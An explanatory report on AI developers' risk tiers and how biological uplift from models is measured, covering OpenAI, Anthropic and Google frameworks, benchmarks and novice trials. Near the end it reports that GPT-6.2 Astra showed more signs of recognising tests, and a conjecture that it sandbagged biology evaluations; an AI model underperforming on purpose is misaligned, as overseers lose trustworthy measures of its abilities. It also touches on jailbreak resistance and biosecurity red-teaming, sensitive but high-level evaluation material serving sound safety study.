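| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | High | Critical | Below High |
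| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | High | Critical | High |

GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's Instant models, which answer with little reasoning time, to be classed as High for any risk. Its results were uneven even within biology. It beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but fell short of the 54% scored by a panel of scientists with doctorates on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. It also scored below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4% on a test using 52 protocols that experts had written from their own work and that are not available online.

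On a test of practical knowledge that people rarely write down, GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly above the experts' 80% if OpenAI counted every refused or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, and below 80% otherwise. The model reached the High tier despite its mixed record against experts, partly because the threshold for that tier concerns help for novices. A model with less knowledge than a specialist can still have far more than a science graduate.

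OpenAI based GPT-5.5 Instant's cyber rating on tests at the model's highest reasoning effort, but released it at a low one. In those tests, its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was already rated High, so OpenAI gave it the same rating. It was still much weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking on long tasks. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. A single grade for overall intelligence could not have shown that the model was rated High in two categories and clearly fell short in a third.

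All three GPT-5.6 models are in the High tier for biology and cybersecurity, despite their different prices. Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Luna is cheapest only relative to the other two, whereas OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks that clinicians might give a model, OpenAI scored Luna at 55.7 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, at 51.8. Medical skill is not the same as dangerous biological skill, but the result shows that a company's cheapest current model can surpass its best earlier one.

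OpenAI gave the three models the same rating but adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. For example, it runs Sol and Terra with additional classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. A risk tier sets a standard for reducing the danger, and models can meet that standard with different safeguards.

GPT-6.2 is the clearest example of a model family whose members differ in only one risk category. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra is High in AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported.

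The tests behind that difference cover a small part of intellectual life. In five of the tests, listed by Thezvi, the model has to work out from code and logs why an OpenAI research experiment failed, write small programs that perform a calculation faster on a particular chip, train a small language model more quickly, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. A person could do very well on all five without knowing how to run a school or a restaurant.

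Mowshowitz found a very small gap between Astra and Sol on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, though a number of other tests showed substantial differences. The two models can therefore look almost equal in general capability and still belong in different tiers for one risk. This is partly because any threshold can separate models with similar research skills, so the different ratings do not show how far apart the two are.

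The cyber ratings have some independent support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a simulated attack on a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in September, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber rating is High, failed every time.

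A setup error gave the models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI also pointed out that a real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and any defenders watching the network. Still, the test sharply separates the two Critical models from the High one.

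### How closely danger follows general ability

Dangerous abilities seem to develop along with the rest of a model's abilities, although calling them "narrow" suggests otherwise. The most direct measurement of this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether tests marketed as measures of AI safety actually measure general capability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks that best separates the models. A model's general capability score is the sum of its standardised scores under that weighting. These general scores captured 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks.

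Ren and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on this score and on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical and 0% when they are unrelated. The paper's correlations are negative because it gives models with less hazardous knowledge a better safety score. The figures below omit the minus signs.

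| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Across 26 models, dangerous biological knowledge had a correlation of 87.5% with general capability, which means that a model's places in the two rankings typically differed by about four. GPQA, an ordinary test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, followed general capability less closely, with a correlation of 77.7%.

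Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, however, had a weak to moderate negative correlation with general capability, between −28.4% and −42.8%. More capable models tended to contain more knowledge that was dangerous and, if anything, were slightly easier to jailbreak into revealing it. Developers therefore have good reason to add safeguards as a model's abilities grow.

The high correlations are limited evidence about today's models. The 26 models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time. Two rankings are likely to agree across such a wide range, because large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything. The correlations could be much weaker among only the leading models of 2026. Also, WMDP tests knowledge, whereas a risk threshold concerns the practical help a person gets from a model.

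The correlation comes from models that developers had trained in the usual ways, and it need not hold for others. Researchers use WMDP to check methods that remove selected knowledge from a model, and a method that works should lower the model's score for hazardous knowledge while leaving most other abilities intact.

Recent results from leading models are less consistent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model correctly answered about 61% of a set of difficult virology questions, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra and well above the median expert's 21.6%. It also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge. The scores exclude questions the model refused,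 so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could obtain from it.

Other testers reached different conclusions about the same model. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's own biology tests showed a slight decline at the High level and a small overall gain at the Critical level, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. He favours the explanation that the model recognised some of the tests and did less well than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging. The scores could also be mixed because training improved the model more in some parts of biology than in others. Either way, a new version that is better overall may not have improved equally in every dangerous field.

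A strong correlation between general capability and a dangerous ability is compatible with a low general rating. Ren and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas a general intelligence scale compares them with people. Imagine three models whose biology stands at the 60th, 80th and 94th percentiles of skilled adults, and whose means across all domains are 20, 32 and 43. The models rank in the same order on both measures, so the rank correlation is 100%. Yet even the best model has a mean below 50, and its biology is far ahead of its other abilities. The most generally capable model of its day can therefore also be the most dangerous while still falling well short of human breadth.

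GPT-5 was in the High risk tier for biology even though it had no long-term memory. It could still help a novice work out why an experiment failed, because the novice could describe the problem again in each conversation. Someone using it as a colleague, however, would notice the missing memory within days.

### Training a model only in biology

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which comes close to the third row of the ten-domain table. It is GPT-5.5 with additional training in the life sciences, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. Its abilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

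The additional training did not change the biological rating, because GPT-5.5 was already High and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 remained below Critical. The new model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except one in virology, a subject OpenAI had not specifically trained it in. OpenAI judged its cyber abilities to be no greater than those of GPT-5.5. The company did not repeat the assessment for AI self-improvement, because it had no reason to expect more biology data to affect that ability. Improving one domain can raise a model's tier, as in the invented example, but only if the improvement reaches the next threshold.

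Extra computation can also substitute for specialised training. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation to answer. The Pro version did better on the tests of virology and of knowledge relevant to biological threats, despite having no specialised biology training. A developer that monitored only models built for biology would have missed the stronger performer in those fields.

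OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on 30 October. It also has separate parts for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, although the model is built for biological research. Specialising a model in one field does not remove the abilities it gained from general training, so the developer still has to consider every tracked risk.

### Models that only do biology

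Some biological models have almost no generality. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of human language. It can assess and generate genetic sequences, but it cannot discuss a failed experiment or write an email. It would belong in the narrow column of Levels of AGI, with AlphaFold.

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers chose the aim, selected the designs and did the experiments. The models gave skilled people a new ability but did not give beginners a virologist's skills.

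OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 tiers concern help for people with basic training, who need explanations, corrections and answers to follow-up questions. A chatbot can provide these but a DNA model cannot. Specialised models are more relevant to the upper thresholds, which concern experts and novel threats. Specialised models may also have no risk tier, since the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only those companies' own models.

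A specialised tool can beat a general model at the tool's own task. OpenAI asked GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to design DNA sequences that particular proteins would bind to, and compared the results with those of Ledidi, a simple and freely available program built for this task. OpenAI would have considered the model's ability significant if it had won 80% of the comparisons, but it fell far short of that.

The two kinds of model can also work together, which makes it harder to assess either one alone. In OpenAI's protein test, the general model received predicted structures and confidence scores from a specialised tool, along with a computer and a web browser. OpenAI selected proteins that the tool rated highly, so that the model could not succeed by copying the tool's ranking. OpenAI meant the test to isolate the expert judgement that a general model adds. In real use, a person would benefit from both,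 and a general model might also help a less skilled person operate the specialised one.

One category of dangerous ability is enough to put any model in a risk tier, but that ability usually comes from broad training. In ordinary chatbots, it seems to come largely from the same training that improves everything else, as the correlations in Ren and colleagues' study suggest. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a mixed case, with specialised training added to a broad base model that had already reached High. Only models such as Evo 2 get their dangerous ability from narrow training alone, and they are the least like the chatbots that developers have placed in high risk tiers. A company can therefore produce a more dangerous model just by improving its next general model, without setting out to teach it anything about weapons.

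## How biological uplift is measured

Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The tasks cover only parts of the work on a weapon, or harmless substitutes for it. The cheapest tests put written questions to a model and involve no novices. The most realistic test gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory. The results seem to conflict, because leading models beat specialist virologists on written questions, but novices with access to models completed the laboratory work no more often than novices without it.

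Researchers also express uplift in different ways, which affects how large it looks. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 17% with one. The difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 3.4. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in the other, is about 3.9. The ratio and the odds ratio are close at low success rates, but if success rises from 50% to 80%, the ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

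### Question sets

The most common biological tests are question sets that a computer can mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. It reports that such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Testers can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores, which is much harder with other kinds of test.

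Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, to be the question set most informative about real risk. Its questions concern laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Its designers wanted answers that could not be found on the internet and questions that draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack. In the version described there, 172 of the 279 questions need images, so a score on the text questions alone is not comparable with a score on the whole test.

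Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Strict marking helps explain the low score. In the hardest version, each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. A moderate advantage in knowledge therefore produces a large advantage in score. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each with 75% accuracy, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. With 90% accuracy, it is 59%.

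*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known result from the test's original paper, which is that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had.

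Testers call a test set saturated when it no longer helps them judge how dangerous a model is, but they use different thresholds. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic counted the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average. A month later, Ho and Berg named it as the only widely used set that was not saturated, based on how close models came to a perfect score.

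Once every new model beats the experts, a higher score still shows that a model knows more, but it is weak evidence of whether a novice could now do something dangerous. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Some question sets resemble real work less than the virology set does. In ProtocolQA, for example, models must find errors that the question writers inserted into public laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

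Scores also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only the limits on its answers and who could use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point gap reflects the different limits on answers rather than a difference in knowledge.

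OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability. The method is deliberately cautious, since a model would probably get some of the refused questions wrong. Access to tools can also change a score. OpenAI corrected one of Astra's results from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search in that test and the models it was compared with had not.

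Some tests replace questions with long tasks for a model to finish alone. SecureBio's tasks include writing code for a laboratory robot and designing proteins with specialised software. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored all the experts on the knowledge tests, but its strong results on the longer tasks were "less conclusive".

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on two long virology tasks, each combining design work with laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would have indicated that the model was under the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% that it was over. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Even high scores on both tasks would not have shown how much of the model's ability a novice could use.

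### Planning trials on paper

A planning trial has human participants but involves no laboratory work. Such trials were still rare in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

For that trial, Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a list of the key steps.

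| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis set two thresholds for the ratio. The risk would stay acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or below. The model would create significant additional risk if the ratio was 5 or above, or if the "raw uplift" was at least 0.8. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

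The small groups make the ratio uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. The ratio is also very sensitive to the internet group's score. If that group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have produced a ratio of 3.15, above the lower level.

Ho and Berg could not tell where the two levels came from, and they noticed that the upper one, five times the internet group's score, would be 125%. If full marks are 100%, no group in this trial could have scored more than four times as much as the internet group, however good its model. The alternative level has the same problem if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, because a group would have needed 105%. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme, perhaps to avoid revealing which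 steps matter most, so outsiders cannot tell whether either level was reachable.

Everyone's plans in the trial had critical failures, including those of participants using Opus 4, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that participants were 63% of the way to a weapon. Anthropic described written trials as weak stand-ins for real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from the results, but acknowledged that it was unsure how well they carried over.

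### Novices at a computer

A person has to grade a written plan, but many biological problems have answers that researchers can check. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight question sets and computer tasks. Ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through several written sets over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

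Participants in the AI condition could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, because they report its 95% confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

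On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. The novices' score without AI is little better than guessing, since a person who marked five statements at random would get about 3% of the questions right. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

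AI did not measurably help novices in a long virology exercise. Those without it scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the published paper the exercise was based on, which reduced their need for a model to find the relevant science. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI helps with such work.

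Models working alone often outscored novices who had AI help. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Novices with AI beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found its questions posted in full online.

Most of the written results come from only ten people, though each answered many questions. Some participants were beginners in biology but had experience testing language models and writing prompts. The trial shows that models can help such people solve biological problems on a screen, but not how well they would do with cells and equipment, which Zhang and colleagues called an urgent question.

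### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the same month. It randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so they were fairly close to the novices described in the developers' thresholds.

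The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The core sequence was then growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. A fifth task was measuring genetic material. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The AI group then had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

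Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

This uncertainty arises mainly because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting many more successes. Biologists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also overestimated how many would succeed.

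| Completing the core sequence | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence against the large benefit the researchers had expected, but the trial could have missed a smaller one.

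Other measures favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Novices who get further before failing have learned something, and might finish if given more time.

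To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

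The 1.42 applies to one task, and multiplying it across three would be a mistake. The same statistical model estimated 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8, because Hong and colleagues measured how often people succeeded at practical work, whereas Anthropic's ratio compares marks for written plans.

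The laboratory work was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped workplace, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways. They worked four hours a day, could not study at home, and had eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend far longer. The trial is therefore better evidence of how AI affects individual laboratory skills than of anyone's chance of completing a weapon.

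### Expert testers and simulated laboratories

In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from a model and judge how useful it is. They can explore subjects too dangerous for a trial with volunteers. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists red-teamed Claude Opus 4 for three days and found substantially more risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon. However, the model still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Novices often cannot recognise such errors as a trained person can, so the same wrong answer may hinder a novice more than an expert.

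By November 2026, OpenAI was also trying to measure abilities closer to its Critical threshold, which concerns experts and novel threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model is given a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics for the test. The results were unpublished, so the model should not have been able to learn them in training, but 21 are too few to show small differences between models.

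EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for making predictions in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores the predictions' accuracy and the method's novelty separately. It reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for. The benchmark is exploratory and doesn't involve a person trying to use the model's answer.

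Sequitur Research, an outside tester, had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiments, operated simulated instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes, all without human guidance once a run had started. Sequitur reported a large improvement, but this is hard to translate into risk because OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more informative about a future in which models control automated laboratories than about a novice working by hand.

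OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new threats with a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at the start of a project. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It had trouble combining known biological ideas into new and creative threats.

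That verdict is compatible with a High rating, which requires only that a model help with known threats. It is also some reassurance that the model is below the Critical threshold, but an expert attacker would probably ask more precise questions than the testers did. There were only two testers, and OpenAI withheld the details of their work for safety reasons, so other scientists cannot judge how thoroughly they tested the model.

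### Why high scores and weak trial results can both be true

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two February trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is the natural reading, but the headline figures of 4.16 and 1.42 exaggerate the contrast because only the first is an odds ratio. The trials also differed in their participants and tasks.

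Hands-on skill explains part of the gap. A model can describe how to keep cells free of contamination, but a person has to carry out the movements and recognise healthy cells by eye. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, possibly because watching a procedure teaches it better than reading about it.

Lack of physical skill doesn't fully explain the failures. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, yet novices did much better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI. The AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct these errors of knowledge and reasoning without teaching anyone lab technique. Ho and Berg made the related point in 2025 that virologists do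 not generally rank physical skill far above the other obstacles to making a virus.

Novices also get less out of a model than testers do. Question sets are written in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a novice has to work out what to ask and whether the answer is right. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better, and the group's belief that AI was helping them declined between the second week and the eighth. Zhang and colleagues found that models often outperformed the novices they were helping, which also suggests that novices don't get everything they could from a model.

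The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped, but they could examine this only for the cell-growing task, and their trial was too small to rule out an effect. If uplift is limited in large part because people use the models poorly, it could grow as they get more practice with AI, even if the models stayed the same.

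Tests can also understate what a model can do, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, and the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. The evidence is weaker for biology, where Mowshowitz's suggestion of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is conjecture. Trials with novices are probably less affected, because a student's question about dying cells looks like everyday use.

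The laboratory result is harder to apply to current models because the study used older ones. The AI group began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 and warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Models have since improved on many biological tests, but nobody knows how much that improvement would help a novice with laboratory work.

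As of late November 2026, no research group appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial in which novices used that year's models. Those models have been used in other kinds of laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes experiments with the company Onava in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The experiments tested whether the designs worked and did not require a novice to make the proteins.

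Ho and Berg proposed running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, because a trial for every new model would cost too much. They expected even good trials to leave some doubt. A trial can overstate uplift if it provides equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and understate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker. Results would also arrive late. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 in just over four months in 2026.

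## What "cannot rule out" requires and what an AGI level requires

Uplift trials take months and have wide margins of error, so a developer often has to decide on safeguards before it knows whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Scales of general intelligence use the demonstrated-ability standard, which places a model at a level only after it has been shown to have the required abilities. The two standards lead to different results only when the evidence is inconclusive.

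The standards also require different kinds of evidence. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or software. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people could later get a model to do. A rating on a general ladder requires only a lower bound. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs an upper bound, which failed tests do not provide without further argument.

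### Anthropic's rule of 2025

Anthropic stated the cannot-rule-out standard explicitly when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had to strengthen its protections if its models reached capability thresholds, or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". It gave no figure for "sufficiently far".

Under Anthropic's policy of that month, staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model met this condition if its results on risk-related tests had improved as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would normally improve them, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Otherwise, the company did not have to test further, although the executive in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment.

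In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods of improving it advanced surprisingly fast. The policy listed four requirements:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and argue convincingly that it had not overlooked another route with substantial risk.
- **Tests.** The results had to be strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff also had to explain the results and check that they did not come from a badly designed test.
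- **Realistic effort.** Researchers with resources comparable to an attacker's had to try to get useful help from a version of the model without its safety training, and fail.
- **Forecasts.** Staff had to estimate informally whether further training or better techniques would raise the results before the next full assessment.

Anthropic used these requirements to infer an upper bound on a model's capabilities from failed tests. Each deals with a reason why a low score might be misleading. The chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy then judged whether the case was good enough. The company had promised that if it was not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

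The words "act as though" describe how Anthropic treats a model, not what it believes about the model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected there might be a substantial period in which it would choose to apply the safeguards because it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

The rule applied again after Anthropic moved a model to ASL-3 protections. The company then had to show that the model was far enough from the next set of thresholds not to need ASL-4. Doubt could therefore raise a model's protections more than once, until the company could show that the model didn't need a higher level.

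The rule covered only abilities for which Anthropic had written a threshold, which in 2025 meant CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Cyberattacks were on a separate list of abilities to investigate, so doubt about a model's ability to carry them out did not automatically trigger ASL-3. Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model failed at easier software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that fails at those cannot replace a researcher. Biology has lacked an equally convenient test since leading models began to pass most of the quick ones.

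### OpenAI's and Google's wording

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no equivalent of "act as though". For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory work. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may stop there. If a deeper study still leaves doubt, the group has to use its judgment, because the framework does not specify a default.

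Other parts of the framework favour caution. OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. If a model seems to be deliberately underperforming in tests, the company can use a cautious upper estimate of its true ability. It also requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical.

In practice, OpenAI has gone further than this text. In August 2026, it used the language of the cannot-rule-out standard for Astra's cyber abilities, citing strong results in preliminary tests and expert judgment. This was positive evidence that the model might be near the threshold, which is more than Anthropic's 2025 rule required.

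Google's tests include a margin for error. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. A model that passed them would trigger a plan for reducing the risk. In version 2.0, it attached its alert thresholds to these evaluations. Google therefore asks whether a model may be approaching a dangerous level, whereas Anthropic asked whether it had shown that a model was far enough below one.

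The practical difference depends on how far below the critical level Google sets the alert. A very early alert would catch nearly every model that Anthropic's rule would catch, but a late one could miss a model whose abilities the tests had underestimated. Google also responds in stages, so less depends on one uncertain yes-or-no judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and its tracked levels of April 2026 formalise this. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the update, reports that these levels trigger assessment and protections in proportion to the risk once it becomes significant.

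### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic dropped its "act as though" rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version doesn't include it either. Anthropic now recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" about harm. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument should be that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

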